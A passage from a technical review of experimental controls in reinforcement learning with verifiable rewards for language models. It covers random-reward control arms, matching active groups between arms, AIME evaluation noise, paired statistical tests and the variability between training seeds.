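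The counts need to stay together because permuting individual rewards across the batch would mix easy and hard prompts within each group, which is almost the same as flipping one coin at the overall reward rate. In a related case, *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) computes each model's baseline from rewards pooled over several models, and its control permutes the other models' rewards across prompts before pooling. On the same batches, the permuted pool reversed the sign of the learner's advantage on more prompts than the true pool did, and it changed the advantage by a larger amount. A control like this therefore differs from the treatment in strength as well as in the information the shuffle was meant to remove.

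**Replaying the real arm.** The designs described so far use the control model's own success rate or a rate fixed in advance, so the arms' reward rates and variances diverge during training. Suppose the real arm's success rate rises from 50% to 90% on every prompt. With groups of eight, its share of active groups falls from 99% to 57%, while a shuffled arm whose success rate is still 50% stays at 99%.

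To prevent this, the experimenter can store the number of correct responses for every group in a finished real run. The control arm then uses the same prompts in the same order and assigns each group's stored number of rewards to randomly chosen responses in that group. Each control run is based on one real run, so the analysis should treat their scores as a pair.

Replay suits the narrow question of whether the same amount of updating, at the same times, would have produced the gain without the reward's information. If the aim is to measure everything that follows from that information, replay removes part of the effect, because a shrinking share of active groups is itself a consequence of learning from a correct reward.

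### When the program filters out uniform groups

*Checking the Checkers* also describes DAPO, a training method that discards groups in which all responses have the same reward. If the program keeps sampling until the batch is full, all groups in both arms are active, but this may not solve the matching problem.

But the filter selects different prompts in the two arms. With the success rates in the example, the real arm samples about three groups for each one it keeps. With a more realistic mix of difficulties, the groups it keeps come mostly from prompts of intermediate difficulty. With fair-coin rewards, nearly every group passes the filter, whatever the prompt. The real arm therefore trains on a selected set of prompts and spends more computation on sampling. A within-group shuffle solves this because it preserves each group's success count, which the filter uses.

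*Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control policies, shows how the right control depends on the treatment. Its method adds a score for the quality of each attempt, which can separate attempts that all succeeded or all failed. The control replaces these scores with random ones and keeps the reward scale and the way of computing advantages the same. Because the random scores nearly always vary within a group, the filter usually keeps groups with a uniform outcome. This suits the treatment, whose quality scores are also meant to make such groups useful. The same random scores would be a poor control for a plain success-or-failure reward, which loses every uniform group.

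### Matched controls for length, format and shuffled answers

Fixing the number of rewards per group also works for controls that carry some information. The constructions for length and format are derived from the formulas rather than taken from published runs.

A length-only control counts the m correct responses in a group and rewards the m shortest, breaking ties at random. The advantages have the same values as under the real reward, but are assigned by length rather than correctness. A graded length reward, such as the curve of Xin and colleagues described earlier, instead makes nearly every group active, because eight responses rarely have exactly the same length. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns a difference of a few tokens into full-sized advantages.

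If responses get longer during real training, the control should reward the m longest responses, to test whether greater length alone could explain the improvement. But length may also be related to correctness. If the correct responses in a group tend to be short, rewarding short responses partly rewards correctness, and the control may improve for that reason. The experimenter should report how often the rewarded responses are correct, alongside the rate expected by chance, m/G.

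For a format-only control, the program rewards m randomly chosen readable responses. There are always enough, since every correct response is also readable. This teaches the model to give readable answers and to finish before the length limit, since a response cut off at the limit usually has no final answer. When every response is readable, this control is identical to the shuffle within groups. The difference between the two controls measures the effect of rewarding readability.

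An arm with shuffled references is harder to match to the real reward, because the program can't set how often a response fits another question's answer. Suppose this happens 2% of the time. With groups of eight, the share of active groups is then 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. The share is lower if the matches cluster on a few questions with common answers. If a fifth of the questions have a 10% match rate and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but only about 11% of groups are active.

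A flat accuracy curve in this arm may therefore only mean that the model received few updates. One way to check is to thin the real arm instead of strengthening the control. In the running example, 34% of the real arm's groups are active, and setting the advantages to zero in a random 56% of those groups leaves 15% active. If the thinned real arm still improves while the shuffled-reference arm stays flat, a shortage of updates does not explain the difference. If both stay flat, the control is not a test of the link between questions and answers.

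### Other settings to hold equal

Matched rewards are of little use if the arms differ in other ways. The arms should share:

- the starting checkpoint, the prompts and their order;
- the group size, the batch size and the number of updates per batch;
- the sampling temperature and the length limit;
- the learning rate, the optimizer settings and the clipping threshold;
- the rule for computing advantages and any filter on groups;
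- every loss term that doesn't depend on the reward;
- the number of steps and the rule for choosing the checkpoint to evaluate.

Shao and colleagues kept other experimental details constant across rewards. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, partly because it would have complicated their analysis.

The experiments of Mao and colleagues contain a mismatch that is easy to overlook. As mentioned earlier, the coefficient of their reference term was 0 in the correct-answer arm and 0.01 in the random arm. The name suggests a pull towards a reference model, but the reference model's probabilities enter the loss as constants and have no effect on the gradient. What remains is

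(1/N) × Σ (A_i − 0.01) × ∇ log π

summed over the N sampled tokens, as long as the probability ratios are 1. The random arm therefore subtracts 0.01 from every advantage after normalization. That is small beside advantages of around 1, but it has the same sign at every step.

If the program sampled exactly from the model and weighted every response equally, the score vectors would average to zero, so the extra term would also average to zero. Mao and colleagues sample only from the more likely tokens and average over responses of different lengths, so they do not claim that the extra term cancels. Running the correct-answer arm at 0.01 as well would remove the mismatch.

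In an earlier set of 55 runs from the same study, the random arm used groups of four and groups of eight, but the arm with correct rewards throughout used only groups of four. The random runs with groups of eight therefore have no matching runs with correct rewards throughout. In the main arithmetic experiments, each checkpoint has four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones, so comparing the best run of each arm favours the random arm.

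It also helps to log the share of active groups and the average size of the advantages in both arms at every step. These numbers are easy to collect and show readers whether the match held throughout training.

### What "real minus random" estimates

When the random arm is a fair coin, the difference between the two arms mixes several effects. The controls above can separate them:

real − fair coin = (real − shuffled within groups) + (shuffled within groups − counts swapped) + (counts swapped − fair coin)

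The first difference is the value of knowing which responses are right. The second is the value of concentrating updates on prompts that the model sometimes solves, and the third is the effect of how many groups are active and how lopsided they are. The identity holds whatever the scores are. But each term is a difference between noisy training results, so estimating all three takes many more runs than estimating their sum.

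*What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) divides the advantage of real rewards over random ones in a different way. A model can often improve by becoming more consistent. Majority-vote training rewards each response that agrees with the most common answer in its group, so it needs no answer key. Part of the advantage of real rewards may come from the same sharpening towards common answers, and Gao wants to subtract that part.

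The design compares four conditions: no training, random rewards from a fair coin, majority-vote rewards and real rewards. The total gain over the untrained model is then

(random − untrained) + (majority − random) + (real − majority)

The usual comparison subtracts the random-reward result from the real-reward result, which gives the sum of the last two terms. Gao attributes only the last term to the verifier, which checks answers against an answer key. The results come from a simulator and depend most on the setting for how often the model's most common answer to a question is right. Differences are in percentage points.

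| Most common answer is right | Random − untrained | Majority − random | Real − majority | Real − random | Verifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.3 | −7.6 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 139% |
| 35% | −0.2 | −5.3 | 34.8 | 29.5 | 118% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 28.7 | 72% |
| 65% | −0.2 | 17.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 22% |
| 80% | −0.2 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 12.2 | 5% |

When the most common answer is usually wrong, majority voting reinforces mistakes. The verifier's share of the difference then exceeds 100%, because it includes offsetting this loss. When the most common answer is usually right, majority voting does nearly as well as the real reward, and the verifier accounts for only 5% of the difference.

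Gao calls the difference between the real-reward and random-reward arms a biased estimate of the effect of reward design, but that depends on the question being asked. If the arms are otherwise matched, the difference is a fair estimate of what happens when a correctness reward replaces a random one. It is the wrong estimate of what an answer key adds to majority voting, which requires a majority-vote arm. That arm has its own matching problem, because on a hard question with many different wrong answers, the majority reward still varies within the group, while the real reward is often 0 for every response.

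The shares also do not carry over from one model to another. Gao set a 3-point limit in advance on how much the verifier's benefit could depend on the model's starting strength. The estimated interaction was 8.9 points, almost as large as the average benefit of 9.1.

The simulator is the main limitation. It is tabular, meaning that it stores the behaviour on each problem separately and has no network with parameters shared across problems. Random rewards never change its accuracy by more than 0.3 points. Gao treats this as a successful sanity check, but it also means that the simulator lacks the effect that made random-reward controls interesting. In the main experiment of Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, majority votes by 27.1 and correct answers by 29.1. Real minus random is therefore 7.7 points, of which the verifier contributes 2.0, or 26%. The gain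 from random rewards is by far the largest part of the 29.1 points, and it is close to zero in the simulator.

Gao also reports "re-audits" of two published results, one for models like Qwen-Math and one for models like OLMo and Llama. Both use simulated model families, in which the most common answer is right 80% and 35% of the time, respectively. The calculation uses no scores from the published runs, so the verdicts describe only the simulator's behavior at those two settings and are not evidence about the original experiments.

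The simulated pilot and main results also seem inconsistent, and the discrepancy is unexplained. In a pilot where the most common answer was right 25% of the time, the estimated effect of majority voting was +0.6 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.3. The main results on either side of that setting were −7.6 points at 20% and −5.3 at 35%.

The only check with a real language model involved no training. Gao sampled six answers to each of 24 grade-school mathematics problems from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Individual answers were right 35% of the time, majority answers were right 46% of the time, and 71% of the problems had at least one right answer among the six. Gao attributes the rise from 35% to 46% to consistency and the rise from 46% to 71% to the verifier. But reaching 71% requires using the answer key to pick a response at test time, which a trained model cannot do.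 With 24 problems, the gain from majority voting amounts to two or three questions.

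## Repeated evaluations and the noise on small benchmarks such as AIME

A matched control arm removes systematic differences between two rewards, but the scores still contain noise from the test itself, and this noise is largest on small benchmarks. Many RLVR papers report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it and a guess is rarely correct. There are two 15-question exams each year, so one answer changes the score on a year's 30 questions by 3.3 percentage points.

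### The noise of a fixed model

A fixed model that solves question i with probability p_i has the avg@k variance introduced earlier, which follows because the variances of independent answers add:

Var = (1/(nk)²) × Σ k p_i(1 − p_i) = (1/n²) × Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / k

The variance is largest when every p_i is 0.5. With 30 questions and one answer each, the standard deviation is then 0.5/√30, or 9.1 percentage points.

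The textbook binomial error, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n), is usually larger. At an average accuracy p̄ of 30% on 30 questions it is 8.4 points. It treats the questions as a random draw from a large stock, so it also covers the luck of getting an easy or a hard set. The identity that split the variance of a coin reward in the previous section applies here too:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i between questions

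Averaging over k answers per question divides the variance from sampling answers by k but doesn't change the variance from the choice of questions. For example, a model might always solve 5 of 30 questions, solve 8 of them half the time and never solve the other 17, for an average accuracy of 30%.

| Answers per question | Standard deviation on these 30 questions | Standard deviation on a fresh draw of 30 |
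|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 8 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 7.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.9 |

A common mistake is to treat 32 answers to each of 30 questions as 960 independent trials. The binomial formula then gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too large for estimating accuracy on these 30 questions and far too small for estimating accuracy on new ones.

### What repeated evaluations found

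The p_i are unknown, but researchers can measure the noise directly by retesting the same weights with a new evaluation seed, the random number that fixes the sampled answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) did this 20 times for each of nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a 40-question set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 2023).

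They describe the standard deviations as 5 to 15 points. A standard deviation of 15 points is impossible if answers are independent, since the maximum is then 9.1 points on AIME and lower on the two larger benchmarks. Their own table of results over ten seeds also contradicts it, because no standard deviation on AIME exceeds 8.9 points and most are between 3 and 7.

The figures may be ranges instead. The highest and lowest of 20 normally distributed scores are 3.7 standard deviations apart on average, so a range of 15 points suggests a standard deviation of 4. That is a little low for these nine models, whose standard deviations on AIME 2024 run from 3.2 to 7.7 in the table, which is the better guide to the noise.

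It also shows that the formula can understate the noise. If answers were independent, the standard deviation on MATH-500 would be at most 2.2 points, yet two models have standard deviations of 5.5 and 6.5 over three seeds. Something probably shifted many answers at once in those runs. Repeated evaluations can reveal such variation, while the formula covers only the noise from sampling answers.

This much noise can invalidate published claims. The developers of three Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, including AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the models over ten seeds on AIME 2024 and measured 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The largest gain was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.6.

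The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on solutions written by a much larger one. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists 64 evaluations of it on AIME 2024, with one answer per question. The scores average 31.2% and range from 20.0% to 43.3%. In a third of all pairs, the two scores differ by 10 points or more, although the weights are identical.

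Newer work reports the noise after averaging. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the researchers sampled 128 answers per question from one checkpoint and divided them into 16 evaluations of eight answers each. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tested three checkpoints of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under three evaluation seeds, with 32 answers per question. Multiplying each standard deviation by √k puts all four sources on the same scale:

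| Source | Scores per model | Answers per question in each score | Standard deviation on AIME 2024 | Rescaled to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1-Distill 1.5B | 10 | 1 | 4.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Sun and colleagues, R1-Distill 1.5B | 64 | 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, further trained R1-Distill 1.5B | 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Gkountouras and colleagues, Qwen3 4B | 3 | 32 | 0.7 to 1.2 | 4.0 to 6.8 |

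The rescaled values agree well, considering that three scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For small models that solve about a third of the questions, 4 to 7 points is a reasonable first guess for the noise in a single pass through AIME.

Sun and colleagues give a rule for the number of repeats. To get within a margin ε at 90% confidence, an evaluation needs at least (1.645 s/ε)² passes, where s is the standard deviation of one pass. For a margin of one point, their four models needed 69 to 116 passes on AIME 2024 or 2025 and 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark with 198 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 5 points, ten seeds give a standard error of 1.6 points.

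### When more answers do not help

Averaging reduces noise only if the answers are independent. Sun and colleagues also repeated each question up to 16 times with the same seed. For the 1.5B model, the averaged score stopped changing after the first repeat in 37 of 48 cases and after the second in the other 11. An avg@16 score computed this way has about as much noise as a single pass, so each repeat needs its own seed.

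The noise also depends on the metric. Pass@8 counts a question as solved if at least one of eight answers is right, so it reduces the eight answers to a single yes or no instead of averaging them. Xu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.5 points for pass@8 on AIME 2024, against 2.0 for the average accuracy of the same eight answers. Majority-vote accuracy also gives one yes or no per question, however many answers go into the vote.

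Reporting the score of the best checkpoint biases the result upward. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest measured score is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. With one answer per question and a standard deviation of 5 points, this bias is about 8 points. Averaging 32 answers per question reduces it to about 1.4 points. A control comparison should evaluate both arms at a training step fixed in advance, or select checkpoints on one set of answers and report scores from another.

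### Prompts, decoding settings and hardware

Evaluation settings can change a score more than sampling noise does. The untrained R1-Distill 1.5B model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it and 31.2% when Sun and colleagues did, but only 17.5% when Xu and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, while the other two groups allowed about 32,000. The shorter limit is the most likely reason for the low score, because Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy falls when the limit is short.

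The other tests changed one setting at a time. Varying the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, from 0 to 1 moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Varying top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens, moved it by up to 8 points. Prompts also affected accuracy, and instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat template.

The same group ran identical tests on five computer clusters. AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 for the 7B version of R1-Distill. Some of this is sampling noise. If each cluster's score averages ten seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of the five scores would differ by 4.4 points on average even with no hardware effect. Chance could therefore explain the 6-point spread, but it would not usually produce one of 8 points.

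Sun and colleagues found smaller effects with 64 answers per question. Switching between public versions of the AIME questions, which handle diagrams differently, changed scores by up to 3.9 points. Placing the instruction before or after the question changed scores by less than 2 points, as did splitting the model over two processors instead of one.

Sampling more answers does not reduce any of these shifts. Using identical settings for the real arm and the control removes the part that affects both equally, but some settings favour one arm. A short token limit penalises whichever arm has learned to write longer responses. A high temperature does less harm to a model whose training has concentrated its probability on a few responses, and training on random rewards can also cause this concentration.

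Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model. In a reward-control experiment, this tuning is fair only if both arms get the same temperature search, run on questions outside the benchmark. A simpler check is to test both arms at two temperatures fixed in advance and see whether the gap between them remains at both.

### The AIME 2024 gap between correct and random rewards

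Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points on AIME 2024 with rewards for correct answers and 10.2 points with random rewards. Both gains are measured from the same untrained score, so the noise in that score cancels when we subtract one gain from the other. The difference is 5.1 points, or about one and a half questions.

The noise of this gap depends on the noise of a single pass for models of this kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues report results for five models from the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family: the base model, the official instruction-tuned version and three models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning. Their standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 3.1 to 5.2 points. With ten seeds, each estimate is only accurate to within about a quarter of its value, so all five are consistent with a common standard deviation of 4 points. The gap between two arms,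 each averaged over k passes, then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 4² / k).

| Answers per question | Standard deviation of the gap | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 points | −6.0 to 16.2 points |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 9.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 2.3 to 7.9 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 3.1 to 7.1 |

With one answer per question, the gap would be smaller than its own noise. With eight or more, evaluation noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although at eight the true gap could still be anywhere from a third of a question to almost three questions. These intervals apply only to two particular sets of weights, and variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

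The same comparison on MATH-500 is much less sensitive to evaluation noise. The gap there is 7.7 points, and its standard deviation from independent sampling is at most 3.2 points, even with one answer per question.

AIME 2025 came out after this family of models and is harder for them. The results of Hochlehnert and colleagues for the three models trained with reinforcement learning show how hard it is to compare gains with a control on this benchmark. The gains in the table have standard errors of 1.5 to 2.0 points.

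| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain over base | AIME 2025 | Gain over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 20.7% | | 8.7% | |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | +2.0 | 10.7% | +2.0 |
| LIMR | 30.7% | +10.0 | 7.8% | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | +7.3 | 8.8% | +0.1 |

None of the gains on AIME 2025 is distinguishable from zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the contrast with older questions to overfitting. Another possibility is that the older questions were in the model's original training data. Under either explanation, if the real reward in a reward-control experiment produces no measurable gain, a tie with the random arm is weak evidence that the two rewards are equivalent.

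### Comparing two arms question by question

Both arms normally answer the same questions, and the analysis should use this. Let D_i be the real arm's average on question i minus the control's. The gap is the mean of the D_i, and its standard error for new questions of the same kind is

standard deviation of the D_i / √n

The observed D_i already contain the noise from sampling answers, so this covers both sources. Pairing cancels most of the variation in question difficulty, but it does not reduce the noise for a fixed set of questions, because the two arms' answers are then independent.

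Gkountouras and colleagues train a model towards solutions that reach its own majority answer. After training on 83 AMC questions, the model scored 7.0 points higher than the base model on AIME 2024. They used a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times and recomputes the difference between the two scores each time. The 95% interval was 3.3 to 11.0 points, which corresponds to a standard error of 2.0. Testing each model on a separate set of 30 questions would have given a standard error of roughly 10.

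Across all their paired comparisons on AIME 2024, the intervals imply standard errors of 1.3 to 3.7 points. If Shao and colleagues' 5.1-point gap has a standard error in this range, the gap is 1.4 to 3.9 standard errors. Publishing each arm's accuracy on every question would let readers compute the paired standard error.

Greedy decoding gives each arm one answer per question, so the arms can be compared with an exact sign test. The test ignores questions that both arms solve or both miss, and computes the probability that a fair coin would split the rest at least as unevenly. If, out of 30 questions, the real arm alone solves four and the control alone solves one, the real arm leads by 10 percentage points, but the two-sided p-value is 0.375. The smallest lead that gives a p-value below 0.05 is six questions to none, or 20 points.

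### Why the usual intervals fail on 30 questions

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the score itself. This assumes the score is roughly normally distributed, which may not be true for a small test, especially when the score is near 0% or 100%. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper in which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue against this approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions.

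Three right answers out of 30 give a nominal 95% interval from −0.7% to 20.7%, which includes impossible values. Zero right answers give an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model can never solve such a question. These failures are common when accuracy is low. If the true accuracy is 5%, the model gets all 30 questions wrong 21% of the time, and the interval contains the true value only 78% of the time.

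The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value instead of from the observed score. It contains every accuracy p for which

|score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6% for three right answers out of 30, and from 0% to 11.4% for no right answers. It suits a single pass over the benchmark, with the questions treated as a random sample. When each question is answered several times, n must still be the number of questions, 30, so the formula no longer applies directly and the analysis should resample or compare whole questions.

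The bootstrap only partly solves the problem. With 30 questions, its simple percentile interval is about 6% narrower than the corresponding t interval, and resampling cannot account for kinds of question missing from the set. If the arms differ on only three or four questions, the result depends almost entirely on how often the bootstrap redraws those questions.

### Pooling years and benchmarks

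The direct way to reduce this noise is to use more questions. The model that gained 7.0 points on AIME 2024 gained only 2.5 on AIME 2025, with an interval from −1.9 to 6.8. When Gkountouras and colleagues pooled the 60 questions from both years, the gain was 4.7 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 7.7. The pooled interval is narrower than either year's and excludes zero.

The pooled figure estimates the average effect over the two years. If the effect is different on older questions because they were in the model's training data, that average may not describe either year well. The two gains differ by 4.5 points with a standard error of about 3, which is too imprecise to tell whether the effects differ. It is best to report both years next to the pooled result and to decide on pooling before seeing the scores.

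Averaging whole benchmarks with equal weight can add noise. Suppose AIME has a standard deviation of 4 points and MATH-500 has one of 1 point. Their equally weighted average has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, about twice that of MATH-500 alone. Benchmarks with the same name can also differ in size. "AMC 2023" has 40 questions in the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, but 83 in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Gkountouras and colleagues.

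The strongest current models solve nearly all AIME questions, so the exam no longer separates them. But reward-control experiments need models small enough to train many times, and these still have room to improve. Gkountouras and colleagues found that their base Qwen3 model averaged 36.1% on AIME 2026 with responses limited to 4,608 tokens. The questions on a new exam also cannot be in the training data of an older model.

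But each year adds only about 30 questions. Gkountouras and colleagues kept 29 from 2026 after dropping one with a disputed statement. Their AMC-trained model gained one point in average accuracy, which they treat as noise. Its majority-vote accuracy rose from 51.7% to 58.6%, a difference of two questions. Halving a paired standard error of 2 points would take 120 questions, or four years of exams.

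## Repeated training runs and the spread between seeds

More questions and more sampled answers give a more precise score for one trained model, but measuring the spread between seeds requires training the same arm several times. Mao and colleagues trained more than 900 models and report each model's final score, so most of the calculations in this section use their results.

They started from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They used 25 checkpoints from pretraining, which is mostly on web text, and 12 from mid-training, a later stage on a smaller, curated mixture. For each checkpoint, they ran four seeds with rewards for correct answers and eight with rewards decided by a fair coin flip. Each run had 500 steps, and each step used four responses to one arithmetic word problem generated from templates. The runs trained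 only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a network whose original weights stay frozen.

The test used greedy decoding on the same 200 problems, and the training problems came in a fixed order, so the seed could change only the sampled responses, the coin flips and presumably the adapters' initial values.

### Eight runs from one checkpoint

The first mid-training checkpoint had the largest mean gain from random rewards, the 26.8 points mentioned earlier.

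| Reward | Final accuracy of each run (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 2.5, 5.0, 16.0, 17.5, 59.0, 67.5, 77.0, 77.5 | 40.3 | 33.0 |
| Correct answers | 98.5, 99.5, 99.5, 100.0 | 99.4 | 0.6 |

The standard error of the random arm's mean gain is 33.0/√8, or 11.7 points, and the 95% t interval runs from −0.8 to 54.3. Despite the large average gain, these eight runs do not quite rule out a true mean gain of zero.

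Four of the eight runs ended 45.5 to 64.0 points above the start, and the other four ended between 11.0 points below it and 4.0 above, so no run gained close to 26.8 points. A band of two standard deviations around the mean score would run from −26% to 106%. The scores seem to form two clusters, each with a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the difference between the clusters accounts for 95% of the variance.

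A more useful summary gives the share of runs in the upper hump and the average gain in each:

mean gain = 0.5 × 56.8 + 0.5 × (−3.3) = 26.8

The share of high runs is the least certain part. Four high runs out of eight are compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 84%. If the average gain within each group of runs is held fixed, the mean gain could be anywhere from 6 to 47 points.

A distribution with two humps is especially misleading in small studies. If half of all runs land in each hump, three runs will all land in the same hump one time in four. The experimenter would then see a standard deviation of about 8 points and a mean about 30 points from the true mean, and couldn't tell from those runs that anything was wrong.

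### The best run improves as runs are added

A small set of runs can easily miss rare high scores, as happened with the last mid-training checkpoint, which starts at 20.5%. Among its first eight random-reward runs, the highest final score was 23.5% and the standard deviation was 8.5 points. Mao and colleagues later trained 24 more seeds, two of which reached 75.5% and 78.0%, and the standard deviation over all 32 runs is 19.1 points. The mean hardly changed, from 13.8% to 14.0%, and is still below the starting score.

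The next table gives the average best score over all possible selections of N runs from those available at the two checkpoints.

| Runs selected (N) | Average best score, first checkpoint | Average best score, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 14% |
| 2 | 60% | 23% |
| 4 | 74% | 34% |
| 8 | 78% | 48% |
| 32 | | 78% |

At the last checkpoint, the average best score rises from 14% to 78% as more runs are included, although the training procedure stays the same. Eight runs chosen at random from the 32 have a 44% chance of including at least one of the two highest-scoring runs. Mao and colleagues plot the best run at each checkpoint, so a peak or trough in their curves can depend on which eight seeds they happened to use. They warn that the best score estimates neither the average result nor the limit of the model's ability.

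Choosing the best score within a run also inflates the result. In tests every 100 steps, 35 of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints scored 50% or more at least once, but only 15 did so at step 500. In a related experiment with general-knowledge questions as training prompts, one run rose from 18.5% at step 400 to 86.5% at step 500, and another fell from 86.0% at step 300 to 22.5% at the end.

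### The average over all mid-training checkpoints

The 26.8-point gain is also the highest of twelve checkpoint averages, which range down to −11.8. Over all twelve, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points. The same eight seeds recur at every checkpoint, so the 96 runs may not be independent. Averaging over checkpoints within each seed, as Mao and colleagues do in their comparisons, leaves eight observations and gives a 95% interval of −2.7 to 10.1 points for the average gain.

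This precaution is reasonable because one seed was below its starting score at all twelve checkpoints. If results at different checkpoints were independent, the chance of this happening to at least one of the eight seeds would be about 0.5%.

Random rewards produced large gains in some runs from mid-training checkpoints, but the average gain was only 2.4 points higher than from pretraining checkpoints. Average final scores were 17.3 points higher from mid-training checkpoints, and 14.9 of those points were already present in the starting scores. High scores differed much more clearly, with 15 of the 96 random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints finishing at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 from pretraining checkpoints.

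### Sixteen replicates with identical responses and rewards

A later checkpoint may respond more strongly because it is more accurate. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that more accurate models benefit more because they produce fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. In ordinary training, this effect is hard to separate from other differences between models because each model learns from its own responses.

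Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of the responses by generating the responses in advance. The last checkpoint from pretraining and the first from mid-training, both with frozen weights, each wrote four responses to each of 500 questions. The researchers then trained each checkpoint on each set of responses, which gives four combinations, and repeated the whole procedure 16 times.

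All four training runs within a replicate used the same 2,000 coin flips and the same initial adapter values. The two models that shared a set of responses were also trained on the same text, so the same number of wrong responses were rewarded for both. Any systematic difference between their results must come from the starting models. The responses, coin flips and initial adapter values all changed between replicates.

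| Responses written by | Model trained | Starting score | Mean final score | Standard deviation | Highest | Runs gaining over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining model | Pretraining model | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.5 points | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| Pretraining model | Mid-training model | 13.5% | 18.0% | 21.2 | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Mid-training model | Pretraining model | 2.5% | 5.4% | 4.0 | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
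| Mid-training model | Mid-training model | 13.5% | 27.2% | 16.3 | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

When both models trained on the mid-training model's responses, the mid-training model gained an average of 10.7 points more than the pretraining model (95% interval 3.3 to 19.0). When both trained on the pretraining model's responses, the mid-training model gained 3.9 points more (95% interval −5.1 to 14.8).

The 3.9-point advantage comes entirely from one replicate, in which the mid-training model reached 80.0%. Without that replicate, the difference is −0.2 points. The pretraining model gained more in nine of the 16 pairs.

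Only one of the six comparisons planned before the experiment remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It compared how far the models' scores moved, in either direction, when they trained on the pretraining model's responses. The mid-training model's score moved by 13.6 points on average and the pretraining model's by 1.8. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the starting model affects the size of the change than that it affects the direction.

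Giving both models the same responses and coin flips removed a rival explanation but did little to reduce noise. Across the 16 replicates, the correlation between the two models' final scores was only 0.13 with the pretraining model's responses and 0.02 with the mid-training model's, so coin flips that helped one model were not much more likely to help the other.

The result also depends on how the test finds an answer. The main scoring rule searches the whole output, but some models answer the question and then invent another one. An alternative rule ignores everything after the start of a new question. Under this rule, the pretraining model's score, which hardly changed under the main rule, falls from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the responses used. The mid-training model's score rises from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%.

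These runs had no clipping, reference term or weight decay, and neither model learned from fresh responses. The spreads in the table may therefore differ from those of ordinary GRPO training from the same checkpoints.

### How large the spread is in other experiments

Repeated runs of other arms and models have standard deviations from less than one point to more than 30.

| Study | Model | Training | Test | Runs | What the seed changed | Standard deviation |
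|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, first mid-training checkpoint | Random rewards | Arithmetic, greedy | 8 | Responses, coin flips, probably adapters | 33.0 points |
| Mao and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, last mid-training checkpoint | Random rewards | Arithmetic, greedy | 32 | As above | 19.1 |
| Mao and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, first mid-training checkpoint | Correct rewards | Arithmetic, greedy | 4 | Responses, probably adapters | 0.6 |
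| Mao and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B, second mid-training checkpoint | Correct rewards | Arithmetic, greedy | 4 | Responses, probably adapters | 32.9 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Random rewards, random tokens after a mathematics instruction | Arithmetic, greedy | 8 | Responses, coin flips, probably adapters | 31.8 |
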